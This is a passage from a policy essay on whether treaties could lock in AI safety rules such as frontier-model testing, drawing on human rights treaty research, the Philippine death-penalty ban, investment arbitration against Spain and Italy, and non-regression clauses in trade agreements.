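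A delay before withdrawal leaves time for renegotiation as well as elections. In 2018 Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail. Other members agreed to changes that lowered American costs, and he took back the notice before the one-year waiting period ended. An AI incident during a notice period could also change a government's mind, much as incidents in the summer of 2026 increased the pressure on the Trump administration to seek safety commitments from developers.

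A year's notice is long by the standards of AI development. Finke puts the US lead over China at about seven months and notes that developers have built a frontier data center in as little as four months. A country that had to keep limiting training for twelve months after giving notice could lose its lead to a rival outside the treaty. Finke therefore recommends only four months' notice for a treaty that limits training, which is shorter than most of the notice periods Koremenos and Nau studied.

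A testing rule is easier to keep in force because it delays releases by weeks and does not stop a country from developing stronger models. Even if the government withdraws at the end of the year, officials will have tested every covered model released before then, provided the government keeps enforcing the rule.

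## Human rights treaties, courts and citizens

Human rights treaties are the closest precedent for a treaty that protects AI safety rules. They govern what a state does at home, and other states have little reason to enforce them. A country that breaks a trade agreement can expect its partners to raise tariffs in return. But Hathaway (2007) points out in *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?* that no government would threaten to torture its own citizens because another had tortured its own.

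Other states don't seem to reward membership either. In *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2012) reports that she and Richard Nielsen found almost no evidence that countries received more aid, trade or investment after ratification. A country that left would therefore probably have few such rewards to lose. If these treaties restrain later governments, most of the pressure has to come from inside the country. An AI treaty might get more help from abroad, because a dangerous model can harm people in other countries.

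### Three routes to influence

Simmons (2009) argues in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* that a ratified treaty can change domestic politics through the political agenda, lawsuits and citizens who organize.

The agenda route works only if the government already favors the rule. A government might oppose the death penalty but never find the right moment to abolish it. Once a treaty on the subject is open for ratification, not joining looks like support for executions. The treaty also gives a president who has little power to introduce bills a finished text to put before the legislature. This can help create an AI safety rule, but it does little to protect one from a president who wants it gone.

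Lawsuits can restrain a hostile government if the courts will apply the treaty, the judges are independent, and people know their rights and can find a lawyer. Independence matters because the defendant is usually the government or one of its allies. Simmons cites a ruling by Israel's Supreme Court that some interrogation methods broke the country's obligations under the UN convention against torture. Parliament could still have authorized the methods by passing a law that openly overrode those obligations, but it would have had to defend that law in public.

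Some scholars doubt that court victories achieve much. Gerald Rosenberg has argued that the American civil rights movement was succeeding anyway and that litigation added little. Simmons replies that lawsuits also publicize a cause and attract supporters, sometimes even when they fail.

Simmons argues that citizens organize when they value a right and think they have a chance of winning it. Ratification can make them value the right more and think success more likely, because it shows them that their government has accepted the right and gives others a reason to join them. Opposition politicians can accuse the government of breaking its word, and companies that depend on good foreign relations may want it to keep its promises.

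Simmons tested part of this idea on students and academics in the United States and Colombia. She asked whether their country should limit psychological abuse of detainees even if that made intelligence harder to collect. Half of them also read that a treaty their country had ratified banned such abuse. This raised the share answering yes from 56% to 67% in the United States and from 37% to 50% in Colombia. Well-informed people at universities and academic conferences probably care more about treaties than most voters do.

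Simmons expects human rights treaties to matter most in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. Citizens of a stable democracy already have most of the rights in question, and citizens of a dictatorship have little hope of winning them. But even an old democracy can easily repeal AI safety rules, so its citizens could have a reason to organize to protect them, as well as the freedom to do so.

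### What the studies found

The first large studies were discouraging. In 2002 Oona Hathaway compared the human rights records of 166 countries and found that those that had ratified treaties often had no better records than those that had not, and sometimes had worse ones. Countries with bad records also ratified treaties about as often as those with good records. Hathaway's *The Cost of Commitment* repeats figures from the 2002 study showing that 47% of the countries with the most recorded acts of genocide had ratified the Genocide Convention, compared with 50% of those with none. For the convention against torture, the share was about 40% in both groups.

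Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui reached a similar conclusion in 2005 from data on government repression between 1976 and 1999. Many governments ratified treaties for show, and repression sometimes grew worse afterwards. But countries with closer ties to international campaign groups tended to improve, which suggests that treaties need people to use them.

Later work separated countries by political system. Hathaway (2007) reports that full democracies that ratified the torture convention had less torture than they would have had without it, while non-democracies had more. The results for the main treaty on civil and political rights were similar. Simmons (2009) found improvements on average across civil rights, torture, women's rights and children's rights, especially in countries between stable democracy and stable dictatorship. She also thinks the bad results for dictatorships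 are easy to exaggerate. Among stable autocracies, members and non-members of the torture convention differed by only about 0.4 points on a five-point scale.

Yonatan Lupu argued in 2013 that courts protect some rights better than others because some violations are easier to prove. A newspaper can easily prove that officials closed it, but a prisoner may have no evidence of torture except his own testimony. Lupu found that members of the treaty on civil and political rights improved their respect for freedoms such as speech, assembly and religion. He found no such improvement on torture, political killings or disappearances, where governments can hide or destroy the evidence.

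The data may have made treaties look worse than they are. Christopher Fariss has argued that human rights monitors became stricter over time, so the same conduct earned a lower score in 2000 than in 1980. Many countries ratified treaties over the same period, which made ratification look harmful. When Fariss corrected for the stricter standards in a 2018 study, ratification was associated with better treatment. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov dispute his method, and the size of any improvement remains uncertain.

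Together, these studies suggest that human rights treaties have a modest effect where courts are independent, campaigners are active and violations are easy to see. The repeal of an AI safety rule would be easy to see, but it would be much harder to prove that officials had quietly stopped reading companies' test results.

### Do treaties constrain or screen?

The selection effect can make a treaty that changes nothing look effective. Suppose that 50 countries already want to keep a rule and 50 do not. With or without a treaty, 90% of the willing countries and 30% of the others will keep it. If all the willing countries join a treaty and the others stay out, the share of countries keeping the rule will be 60 percentage points higher among members than among non-members.

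Jana von Stein raised this problem in "Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?" (2005), which studied a commitment to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Under Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement, members can promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Simmons had found in 2000 that countries that made this promise were less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein pointed out that the IMF encouraged countries to make the promise only when they seemed able to keep it. When she used a statistical model that covered both the decision to make the promise and the behavior that followed, much of the promise's apparent effect disappeared.

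Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year. They matched countries that had accepted the obligation with similar countries that had not, and still found fewer restrictions among those that had. But matching accounts only for differences that researchers have measured. If a government joins and complies because it is privately determined to keep its markets open, researchers who use matching may wrongly attribute its compliance to the treaty. Von Stein's method is designed to account for such hidden differences, but it relies on assumptions about how they work. The exchange showed that simple comparisons overstate the effect of treaties, but not by how much.

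The problem may be worst among democracies, where treaties otherwise seem to work best. Hathaway argues that a democracy with a poor record has more to fear from joining, because its courts and voters may enforce the treaty. Her data on who joins broadly fit this account. If she is right, the democracies that join would tend to be those that need to change least.

The legal scholar Joel Trachtman raises a related objection, that a treaty is redundant if a state already means to respect a right and irrelevant if it does not. Simmons answers that repetition makes law more durable. With Zachary Elkins and Tom Ginsburg, she found that countries were more likely to respect a right that appeared in both a treaty and their constitution, partly because people then had more places to challenge a violation. Trachtman's objection also depends on a state's intentions staying fixed, while lock-in is meant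 to prepare for a government with different ones.

### What a fair test of lock-in requires

Most of these studies compare members with non-members, regardless of who is in power. Testing whether a treaty locks in a rule requires a government that inherited the treaty and wanted to abolish the rule. Studying a newly elected government reduces the selection problem, because that government did not choose to join, but the courts, parties and voters that made the country join may still be there to defend the rule.

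The test also requires an estimate of how long similar rules last without a treaty. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff has made one for American state policies. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reports that he traced more than 800 policies put to close referendums since 1900. A policy that wins 51% of the vote has about as much support as one that wins 49%, so comparing the two shows the effect of passage itself.

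Passing a referendum made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force. Just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed were also in force, because many of them passed later.

Ordinary domestic rules can therefore last a very long time. Even if 80% of treaty-backed rules had survived for decades, that alone would be no reason to credit the treaties.

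But most of the policies in this study lasted because people stopped thinking about them. Freitas-Groff found little sign that voters changed their minds or that policies built up their own support. Policies that received more news coverage or directly affected more people were less likely to last. Frontier AI rules attract a lot of attention and have powerful opponents, so 80% is probably too high a baseline for them. The best comparison would be with rules that a new government tried to repeal, but nobody seems to have collected those cases.

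### The death penalty in the Philippines

The Philippines comes close to a fair test. Its 1987 constitution banned the death penalty but let Congress restore it for "heinous crimes", and Congress did so in 1993. President Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo abolished it again in 2006 under pressure from the Catholic Church, according to Human Rights Watch (2020). More than 1,200 prisoners left death row, according to the International Bar Association's *Philippine President and politicians push for return of death penalty*.

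In November 2007 the Philippines ratified a UN protocol that forbids executions. The protocol has no exit clause, and the International Commission of Jurists' *Memorandum on the Second Optional Protocol* (2017) concluded that the country could not lawfully leave it. The constitution still allowed Congress to restore the death penalty but did not require it to, so the country could obey both the constitution and the protocol.

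Rodrigo Duterte won the presidency in May 2016 after promising to bring back executions. The House of Representatives passed his bill by a large majority on 7 March 2017, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Philippines and the Death Penalty*. Media reports said the speaker had threatened to take committee posts away from members who voted against it.

The treaty had its clearest effect in the Senate. At a hearing on 7 February 2017, Senator Franklin Drilon asked a Justice Department lawyer how the country could escape its obligation. The lawyer could not tell him, according to Fonbuena's *Gov't lawyer fails to defend death penalty bill in Senate*. Committee chairman Richard Gordon suspended the hearings until the department produced a legal opinion.

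The delay came while the bill's fate in the Senate was uncertain. In March the Senate's president still thought the vote "too close to call", according to BusinessMirror, a Philippine newspaper. In April Drilon estimated that at least 13 of the 24 senators would block the bill, including seven from the majority bloc, according to Prison Insider, a website about prisons. The treaty had given members of that bloc a legal reason to hold up one of the president's main promises, much as Simmons's theory predicts. Drilon said after the hearing that the treaty had killed the bill, but he opposed the bill and so had good reason to make it look legally impossible.

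Domestic opposition was also strong. Catholic bishops led marches, urged churchgoers to lobby their representatives and said they would support a challenge in the Supreme Court, according to the National Catholic Reporter. The treaty does not easily explain later events either. Duterte's allies won the 2019 midterm elections by a landslide, and the House passed another bill in March 2021, but the Senate did not pass it. Two prominent senators who had written bills to restore the penalty, Panfilo Lacson and Vicente Sotto, dropped their support that year. According to the Commission on Human Rights' *Statement of Commissioner Karen S. Gomez-Dumpit*, their main reason was the risk of executing an innocent person.

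One way to separate these causes is to compare the current ban with the country's earlier abolition, which lasted less than seven years. The Church opposed the death penalty then too, but Congress restored it in 1993, so Church opposition alone does not explain why the ban has lasted since 2006. The Philippines had not yet joined the protocol in 1993, but the treaty was far from the only thing that had changed by 2017. Many more countries had abolished the death penalty, and Filipinos had lived through a period of executions.

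The treaty behind the International Criminal Court allows a country to withdraw on one year's notice. After the court's prosecutor began examining killings in President Duterte's campaign against drugs, Duterte gave notice in March 2018 that the Philippines would leave. The year before, 14 senators had supported a resolution saying that withdrawal from any treaty needed the Senate's consent (*Senate nod needed to end treaty, says resolution*). Duterte did not ask for that consent, and the country's membership ended in March 2019.

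The missing exit clause may not be what saved the ban on executions. Duterte could leave the court by sending a letter, but restoring the death penalty required a new law, so he would have needed the Senate's votes even if he had found a way out of the protocol.

The protocol probably delayed the bill in 2017, and it may have decided the outcome while the vote was close. After that, domestic opposition seems to have been enough to block the bill. The case is still some of the best evidence for lock-in, because a popular president tried for years to remove a rule and failed. Attempts to restore executions have continued under his successor, including a bill to execute corrupt officials by firing squad, which Basilio describes in *Bill eyes death penalty for corruption*. The ban was still in force in June, when ADPAN's *Two Decades Later The Philippines Celebrates 20th Anniversary of Death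 Penalty Abolition* (2026) marked the anniversary.

The ban did not stop police from killing thousands of drug suspects without trial during Duterte's presidency, and he did not need a Senate vote for those killings. A government that cannot repeal an AI testing rule might likewise try to get around it, for example by leaving the testing agency without staff.

### Who would defend an AI safety rule?

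A prisoner facing execution has an obvious reason to sue, and a court can identify who will be harmed and how. A rule on testing frontier models protects almost everyone a little, against disasters that may never happen, so if a government repealed it, nobody could show that they would be a victim of the next AI-assisted cyberattack.

American federal courts would probably reject most such cases. They generally require the person suing to show a concrete injury that has already happened or is imminent, and a general fear of unsafe AI doesn't qualify. A company might qualify if the repeal cost it money, for example if a testing firm lost customers or a developer lost the advantage it had gained by complying early. But these companies' interests would only partly match the public's, and a developer might decide that it gained more from the repeal than it lost.

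European climate cases are more encouraging. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster, in a case brought by the environmental group Urgenda on behalf of Dutch residents. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland in a case brought by an association of older women. The court let the association sue but rejected the claims of four of its members because they had not shown that climate change affected them seriously enough. Organizations can therefore sometimes sue on behalf of people threatened by a diffuse future harm, even when those people could not bring a case themselves.

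Both courts relied on the European Convention on Human Rights and could draw on decades of climate science. Judges asked to protect an AI safety rule would have much less agreed evidence about the danger, and the companies hold much of what exists. Lupu's findings suggest that a duty to publish test results would be easier to defend in court than a duty to share them confidentially with officials, because outsiders would notice when publication stopped. Laws that protect employees who report safety problems, as California's SB 53 does, could supply some of the missing evidence.

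Citizens could also put pressure on politicians directly. Simmons notes that scattered groups find it harder to organize and that successful campaigns often depend on people who will not benefit themselves. The campaign against child soldiers could not rely on children to lobby governments. AI safety groups could play a similar role on behalf of the public, and the September 2026 poll suggests that many Americans would be sympathetic. But sympathy puts less pressure on politicians than organization does, and no AI safety group is comparable to the Church that Philippine senators faced, which had members throughout the country, a settled position and long experience of fighting the death penalty.

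Freitas-Groff's results suggest that a rule is safest when people forget about it, while Simmons's routes work only if somebody notices the threat and responds. A new AI incident would renew attention, but a government could repeal a rule in a year without one, when the rule's defenders would find it hardest to rally public support.

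## Investment treaties and the price of reversal

Investment treaties are the clearest existing attempt to make governments pay for reversing a policy. They often let foreign investors sue a state directly for money when it abandons a policy the investors relied on. Citizens who objected to the repeal of an AI safety rule, by contrast, would struggle to get a court to hear their case.

### How an investor makes a state pay

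Rao (2023), in *Large Corporations and Investor-State Arbitration*, counts more than 3,000 investment treaties and trade agreements with investment chapters. Each member promises not to expropriate the investments of investors from other members without compensation. This ban covers *indirect expropriation*, where the investor keeps legal ownership but a government measure takes away most of the investment's value. Members must also give these investors "fair and equitable treatment". Tribunals often interpret this vague phrase to cover expectations the government created, for example by promising stable prices to anyone who built a power plant. Rao found that investors alleged unfair treatment in more than 80% of cases and indirect expropriation in more than 70%.

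An investor that believes a state has broken these promises can usually bring a claim without involving its home government, which might prefer to avoid a quarrel. The case goes to a tribunal, typically of three arbitrators, with each side choosing one. By the end of 2025 there had been more than 1,460 known cases, according to the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment's *Ending Investor State Dispute Settlement mechanisms* (2026).

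A tribunal that finds a breach normally orders the state to pay damages but not to restore the old policy. Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen call this a "breach and pay" system in *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty* (2023).

If the state refuses to pay, the investor can take the award to courts in other countries. Many cases go through the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID). Member states must treat an ICSID award of money like a final judgment of their own courts. The investor can try to seize the state's commercial property abroad, such as bank accounts or payments owed to state companies, but cannot seize embassies or most other property with a public function. The exit cost therefore depends on both the size of the award and the chance that the state will pay it.

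### Obligations that outlast withdrawal

Survival clauses keep a treaty's protection in force for existing investments after a country leaves, so a government cannot avoid these claims by withdrawing before it changes the policy. The Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that covers energy investments in dozens of countries, has one of the longest survival periods. A member can leave on one year's notice, but investments made before it leaves stay protected for another 20 years.

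Spain and the European Union both left the Energy Charter Treaty in the first half of 2025 (Clyde & Co, *Spotlight on Investment Arbitration in Spain*, 2025). Its 20-year survival clause therefore runs until 2045, although EU governments say it does not apply to disputes between an EU investor and an EU state.

Shorter clauses can also outlast several governments. McWard and Park (2024), in *Divided We Fall, United We Prosper?*, cite Bolivia's treaty with the United States, which took effect in 2001. Bolivia's left-wing government ended it in 2012, but American investments already in the country kept their protection for ten more years.

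A president who gives notice of withdrawal in the first week in office can leave a treaty within the same term, but a 20-year survival clause would keep the treaty's protections in force for another five presidential terms. The clause would also make an outdated AI rule harder to correct.

### Spain's broken promise to solar and wind investors

In 2007 Spain's Socialist government offered owners of solar and wind plants generous fixed prices for their electricity. Its decree said that later revisions would not affect plants already running, and investors built far more than the government had planned. Regulated electricity bills did not cover the electricity system's costs, and by 2013 the system owed more than €25 billion.

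The Socialists made the first cuts themselves in 2010. The conservative People's Party won the November 2011 election and later replaced the fixed prices with lower payments. Chambers' *Investor–State Arbitration 2025* (2025) reports that the cuts of 2010 to 2014 led to more than 50 claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, totaling over €10 billion. Spain argued that its changes were proportionate and necessary to keep the energy market stable.

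The threat of claims did not stop the reversal. A group of solar investors began arbitration in 2011, so the new government knew the risk when it made the deepest cuts in 2013 and 2014.

By May 2026 Spain had lost 27 of 52 claims, according to Daily Jus' *2025 Arbitration Year in Review Spain* (2026), though it was still challenging several of the awards. Daily Jus put Spain's debt at about $1.5 billion, on 15 to 24 unpaid awards. But Economía Digital's *España pierde en Singapur la batalla por los 291 millones* (2026) reported in October that the companies involved count 27 unpaid awards, worth about €1.75 billion before further additions. Euro Weekly News' *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026) puts the total at more than €2.3 billion with interest and legal costs.

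Spain has paid very little of this. Chambers reports that in June 2025 Spain paid €32 million to JGC, a Japanese company that won its case in 2021. That is less than 2% of what the companies say Spain still owes before the additions.

Investors have had most success in courts outside the EU:

- **United States:** Four new judgments in October 2026 brought the total against Spain to 13, according to El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026). The Supreme Court had already refused to hear Spain's appeal in a group of these cases.
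- **Australia:** The Federal Court ordered Spain to pay more than €469 million on four awards. The largest, about €291 million, belongs to NextEra, an American energy company that invested through Dutch subsidiaries.
- **Singapore:** Spain lost another case over the NextEra award in October 2026.

Inside the EU, the law favors Spain. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that an investor from one member state may not use the Energy Charter Treaty to take another to arbitration. In March 2025 the European Commission decided that paying one of the awards would be unlawful state aid. In October 2026 a Belgian court ruled for Spain against an investment fund, and Spain recovered €75.7 million, according to Economía Digital's *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables* (2026).

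The old prices never came back. A 2019 decree from a new Socialist government came closest, guaranteeing older plants a return of about 7.4% a year until 2031. Owners who had brought claims could get this return only if they gave up the claims or any compensation. The offer may have been partly a response to the arbitrations, but it fell well short of the 2007 terms.

Foreign investors who used the treaty won awards, whereas Spanish courts rejected virtually all the claims that investors brought at home over the same cuts (Silván and Manzanedo, 2025, in *Investor-State Arbitration 2025*). The treaty put a price on reversing the policy but did not preserve it.

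The ministers who made the cuts could also largely ignore this price. Spain paid JGC more than a decade after the main cuts, under a prime minister from the other party. Even €2.3 billion is less than a tenth of the electricity debt that the cuts were meant to control. A government deciding whether to repeal an AI safety rule would have similar reason to discount compensation that its successors might pay, or might spend years avoiding.

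### Which governments accept these limits

Delay also affects the decision to sign a treaty. *Thinking Ahead* (Blake 2013) examined how long governments could expect to stay in power and how tightly their investment treaties bound them. Governments with longer time horizons kept more freedom to change policy, since they expected to live with the limits themselves. This fits the earlier model of signing, but it does not prove that governments with shorter horizons wanted to bind anyone, since they may have cared less about limits they would never face.

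McWard and Park look more directly for that motive in developing democracies. They argue that right-wing leaders sign investment treaties to restrain later left-wing governments, while left-wing leaders sign them to reassure investors about their own party. As they expected, right-wing leaders signed more treaties when their party also controlled the legislature, and left-wing leaders signed more when theirs did not. This pattern is only indirect evidence of motive, but it concerns ordinary changes of the party in power, which the studies of human rights treaties could not test.

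Brazil and Argentina show why control of the legislature matters. President Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil signed several investment treaties between 1993 and 2002 but lacked a united legislature, and none was ratified. Argentina ratified most of its treaties in the 1990s under President Carlos Menem, who privatized much of the economy. In 2002, during an economic crisis, a later government passed an emergency law. The law led to 32 investor claims in Moehlecke and colleagues' data but stayed in force until 2018. As in Spain, the treaties let investors claim compensation but did not stop the government from changing its policy.

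### When the new rule is the protective one

Investment treaties protect money invested under the old rules, whether the new ones are looser or stricter. *Rockhopper v. Italy* shows how they can be used against a stricter rule. Rockhopper, a British company, wanted to produce oil from the Ombrina Mare field off Italy's Adriatic coast. In December 2015 the Italian parliament restored a ban on new oil and gas projects near the shore, and the government refused the company's application a few weeks later.

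Italy had left the Energy Charter Treaty on 1 January 2016, but the survival clause still covered Rockhopper's investment. In August 2022 a tribunal ruled that the refusal was an unlawful expropriation. It awarded €184 million in damages and about €6.7 million for decommissioning costs, plus interest, according to IISD's *ICSID tribunal finds that Italy committed an unlawful expropriation*. Climate Case Chart's *Rockhopper v. Italy* notes that Rockhopper had sought compensation for its expected profits as well as the money it had spent.

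On 2 June 2025 an ICSID committee annulled the award because one arbitrator had failed to disclose information relevant to his impartiality. Moneta (2025) explains that the committee did not require proof that he was actually biased. It also did not rule that Italy was right to refuse the application.

An investor can bring a claim again after an annulment, and sometimes wins more the second time. Eiser, one of the investors in Spanish solar power, had its first award annulled in 2020, also over an arbitrator's undisclosed ties, in this case to Brattle, the consulting firm that calculated Eiser's losses. A new tribunal later awarded Eiser more than €260 million, over twice the original sum, according to Brattle.

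### Do claims frighten governments?

Critics of investment arbitration argue that governments give up useful rules to avoid being sued, an effect known as *regulatory chill*. If the effect is strong, a treaty could deter repeals as well as new rules, but deterrence is hard to measure.

Tobacco provides some of the best evidence, because companies challenged some anti-smoking rules and left others alone. Carolina Moehlecke's study, summarized in PoliSciData's *Investment Disputes Hit Anti-Smoking Rules*, found that disputes delayed two kinds of rule that companies had challenged but had no effect on related rules that they had not. Crosbie (2016) used interviews and archives and found that legal threats delayed plain packaging (cigarette packs without logos or brand colors) in New Zealand, but not the packaging rules in Australia or Uruguay. These results suggest that a claim deters other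 governments from copying the disputed rule, but not from regulating in general.

In *Do Investor-State Dispute Settlement Cases Influence Domestic Environmental Regulation?*, Berge and Berger (2021) found that investors' claims against environmental measures were followed by less environmental regulation, especially in states with capable bureaucracies. Officials there may be better at spotting legal risks. If so, the countries most able to write good AI rules might also be the most cautious about doing so.

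Moehlecke and colleagues studied what happened to the rules that investors disputed. They could link 371 of the 809 claims filed between 1987 and 2017 to a specific rule. By 2018, governments had changed the rule in the investor's favor in 88 of those 371 cases (24%) and had not changed it in 167. The evidence was unclear in the other 116. Governments changed the rule in 35% of the cases that investors won, but also in 20% of those that the state won, which suggests that fear of damages was not the only cause.

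The 24% figure overstates how often claims lead to rule changes. It includes rules that expired, and Argentina's emergency law probably accounts for 32 of the 88 cases counted. Without those 32 cases, the share would be about 17%. The figure also doesn't show how many rules would have changed if nobody had sued.

Moehlecke and colleagues think governments give way mainly to companies that supply or buy from many local firms. They estimate that a claim substantially reduces a country's trade in parts and other inputs, particularly in the investor's own industry. Rao finds that, across 1,178 cases, governments repealed or amended the disputed measure in 11.7% of those brought by large firms and 5.8% of those brought by small or medium ones. After allowing for other differences, large firms were about eight percentage points more likely to get the measure changed but no more likely to win damages.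 Rao's case studies suggest this is because large firms combine arbitration with lobbying, lawsuits in local courts and diplomatic pressure.

The threat of arbitration can also work before anyone files a claim. In May 2020 Peru's Congress suspended road tolls during the pandemic, and foreign toll operators reportedly threatened arbitration. The government then challenged the law in Peru's Constitutional Court, and its economy minister warned that "we're also going to have to pay compensation". The court struck the law down in August. A government hoping to protect an AI rule would likewise want later ministers to oppose a reversal because of what it would cost. But in Peru the operators had a contractual right to collect tolls, and a domestic court was willing to act quickly.

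### Who could sue over an AI safety rule

In AI, developers have the most money at stake, and new safety rules are more likely than repeals to cost them money. Suppose an American company builds data centers in a country that has no testing rules, and a new government then requires 60 days of official testing before each release. If a treaty covers the investment, the company could claim that the delay has reduced its value. If the two countries have no treaty, the company might have invested through a subsidiary in a third country that has one with the host country, as NextEra did.

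A company that challenged an AI safety rule under an investment treaty would probably lose if the rule applied to every developer and rested on reasonable evidence. In 2016 Philip Morris lost its case against Uruguay's cigarette packaging rules, partly because the tribunal thought a tobacco company should expect regulation to get stricter. AI developers have at least as much warning of stricter regulation. A government that banned a particular model after allowing its developer to spend heavily on it would be in a weaker position, closer to Italy's in the Rockhopper case. Even a weak claim could give a large developer more leverage if local businesses depended on its models.

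Investment treaties could even protect the repeal of a safety rule. If one government abolished a testing rule and foreign developers then invested on that basis, a later government that restored the rule might face claims from those developers. The risk would be greatest if the first government had promised them that the rule would not return.

| Who is affected | Claim against a new safety rule | Claim against the repeal of one |
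|---|---|---|
| Foreign developer | Possible | Unlikely, since repeal usually cuts its costs |
| Domestic developer | None | None |
| Foreign-owned auditor | Unlikely, since the rule brings it customers | Possible, if the government promised that the rule would last |
| Domestic auditor | None | None |
| Member of the public | None | None |

Auditors come closest to having a treaty claim that would protect a safety rule. Suppose a country requires outside audits of frontier models and has an investment treaty with the Netherlands. A Dutch company spends €10 million on a testing laboratory there, then a new government abolishes the audits and the laboratory loses most of its customers. The laboratory would probably count as an investment under the treaty, but selling audits to clients there from Amsterdam probably would not.

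It would be harder to show that the repeal broke the treaty. Spain's investors could cite a decree promising that later changes would not affect existing plants, but most audit rules contain no such promise. Just as a tobacco company should expect stricter rules, an auditor should probably expect some newly elected governments to loosen the rules on audits.

An auditor might also sue a government that kept the rule but stopped enforcing it. Peter Allard, a Canadian who owned a nature sanctuary in Barbados, made a similar claim that the government had damaged his eco-tourism business by failing to follow its own environmental rules. He lost, partly because he could not prove that the government had caused the damage. An auditor could more easily show its losses, since they would appear in its accounts, but it would still need to prove that the government had broken a treaty promise.

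A government could strengthen the auditor's case by signing a ten-year contract with guaranteed fees. If the auditor expected to earn €3 million a year, canceling the contract at the start might cost the next government up to €30 million. That sum would depend on the auditor's lost profits, however dangerous the untested models were. A government that expected billions in new AI investment could easily afford it. The auditor would be compensated, but developers would release their models without audits.

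## Trade agreements that forbid lowering standards

A government that breaks an investment treaty may owe the investor compensation, but it can keep its new policy. If it breaks a trade agreement, its partners can withdraw some of the market access they granted, usually by raising tariffs on its exports, until it restores the old policy.

This pressure works through exporters. Suppose a new government repeals an AI testing rule that the country had promised to keep. A trading partner wins a case over the repeal and puts a 25% tariff on the country's cheese. The dairies may not care about AI, but they now have a reason to want the rule back. Governments often choose tariff targets to create this kind of pressure. In 2018 the EU answered American steel tariffs with tariffs on bourbon and motorcycles, which were made in the home states of the two Republicans who led Congress. Trump still kept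 the steel tariffs on the EU for the rest of his first term.

### The clause in the EU–UK agreement

A *non-regression clause* is a promise not to lower existing standards of protection. Such clauses began appearing in trade agreements in the early 2000s, first in American ones (Gluer 2025, *The Level Playing Field and Determining Trade Impact under Trade Agreements*). During the Brexit talks, the EU feared that Britain would lower labor and environmental standards to undercut European companies. The two sides therefore included non-regression clauses in their Trade and Cooperation Agreement (TCA), which has governed most of their trade since January 2021.

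Travers Smith's *TCA level playing field provisions on labour and social policy* reprints the labor clause. Each part of it matters:

| Words of the clause | Effect |
|---|---|
| "A Party shall not weaken or reduce" | Forbids lowering standards but does not require raising them |
| "in a manner affecting trade or investment between the Parties" | Leaves each side free to make cuts that do not affect EU–UK trade or investment |
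| "its labour and social levels of protection" | Protects the overall level, so a government may replace one law with an equally strong one |
| "below the levels in place at the end of the transition period" | Sets the baseline at 31 December 2020 |
| "including by failing to effectively enforce its law and standards" | Covers non-enforcement as well as repeal |

The environment clause is almost identical, except that its baseline for greenhouse gases is a target. According to Travers Smith's *TCA level playing field provisions on environment and climate change*, the EU may not fall below its goal of a 40% cut by 2030, and Britain may not fall below its share of that goal.

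The fixed baseline in the EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement (TCA) protects only standards that existed at the end of 2020. If a British government improved a labor standard in 2026, its successor could return to the 2020 level without breaking the agreement. The same baseline would protect almost none of today's AI safety rules, because almost all of them are newer. The TCA's clauses also do not cover AI safety, although an AI rule that protected workers' health might count as a labor standard.

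A government that suspects a breach must first ask for talks, and can then request a panel of experts. The losing side does not have to follow the panel's recommendations exactly, but if it fails to end the breach, the other side can suspend some of its own obligations, for example by imposing tariffs. The penalty may not exceed the harm the breach caused. Gluer notes that under some earlier EU agreements, a government could ignore a panel without any penalty. *Protecting Workers' Rights using the EU UK TCA* (Ortino, 2022), a study for Britain's Trades Union Congress, found that even a single breach could support a case if the EU or Britain could prove that it affected trade.

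The TCA also allows *rebalancing measures*, even when neither side has broken a commitment. Either side may act if "significant divergences" in labor, environmental, climate or subsidy policy have "material impacts" on trade or investment. After consultations, it can impose a measure within days unless the other side requests a tribunal, which then has 30 days to rule. The measure must be proportionate and based on reliable evidence. A side that raises its standards could use this procedure against a partner whose standards have not changed. Frequent use can lead to a review of the agreement's trade terms and eventually to their termination.

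By October 2025 neither side had used either procedure. They came closest over a 2023 British law that let employers require some staff to work during strikes in public services. The EU raised concerns in October 2023, and Britain replied that the law did not affect trade. The Labour Party had promised to repeal the law, and did so after winning the 2024 election. The election explains the repeal better than the TCA does. Gluer also doubts that the EU could easily have won a case, because most of the services concerned had no obvious European competitors.

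### Guatemala and the trade condition

The fullest ruling on the words "in a manner affecting trade" comes from a dispute between the United States and Guatemala under CAFTA-DR, a trade agreement that also includes four other Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. The agreement forbids a member's "sustained or recurring" failure to enforce its labor laws if that failure affects trade.

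Unions complained in 2008 that Guatemala was failing to enforce its laws. The two governments signed an enforcement plan in 2013, but Guatemala did not carry out key parts of it, according to ILRF's *Wrong Turn for Workers' Rights*. The panel ruled in June 2017, nine years after the complaint. The United States lost, even though it proved that Guatemala had failed to make employers obey court orders at eight worksites, affecting 74 workers, according to *The CAFTA Guatemala Labor Panel Report* (2017).

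As written, the panel's test was not especially strict. In its report, published by the US trade office (USTR), the panel rejected Guatemala's argument that the United States had to prove a change in prices or trade flows. The United States had to show only that the failure had given "some competitive advantage" to an employer engaged in trade. The panel asked whether the employer exported or competed with imports, what effect the failure had, and whether that effect was large enough to give the employer an advantage.

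The United States did not have enough evidence. For shipping companies at one port, it had to show that they saved money and passed enough of it on to exporters to give those exporters an advantage. It could not show that enough was passed on. The panel found that only one garment maker, Avandia, had clearly gained an advantage, which came from the government's inaction removing the risk that its workers would organize. One case was not a "sustained or recurring" course of conduct. The government's failures might have been recurring when taken together, but the United States had not proved that they affected trade. The panel also had no power to make employers hand over their accounts.

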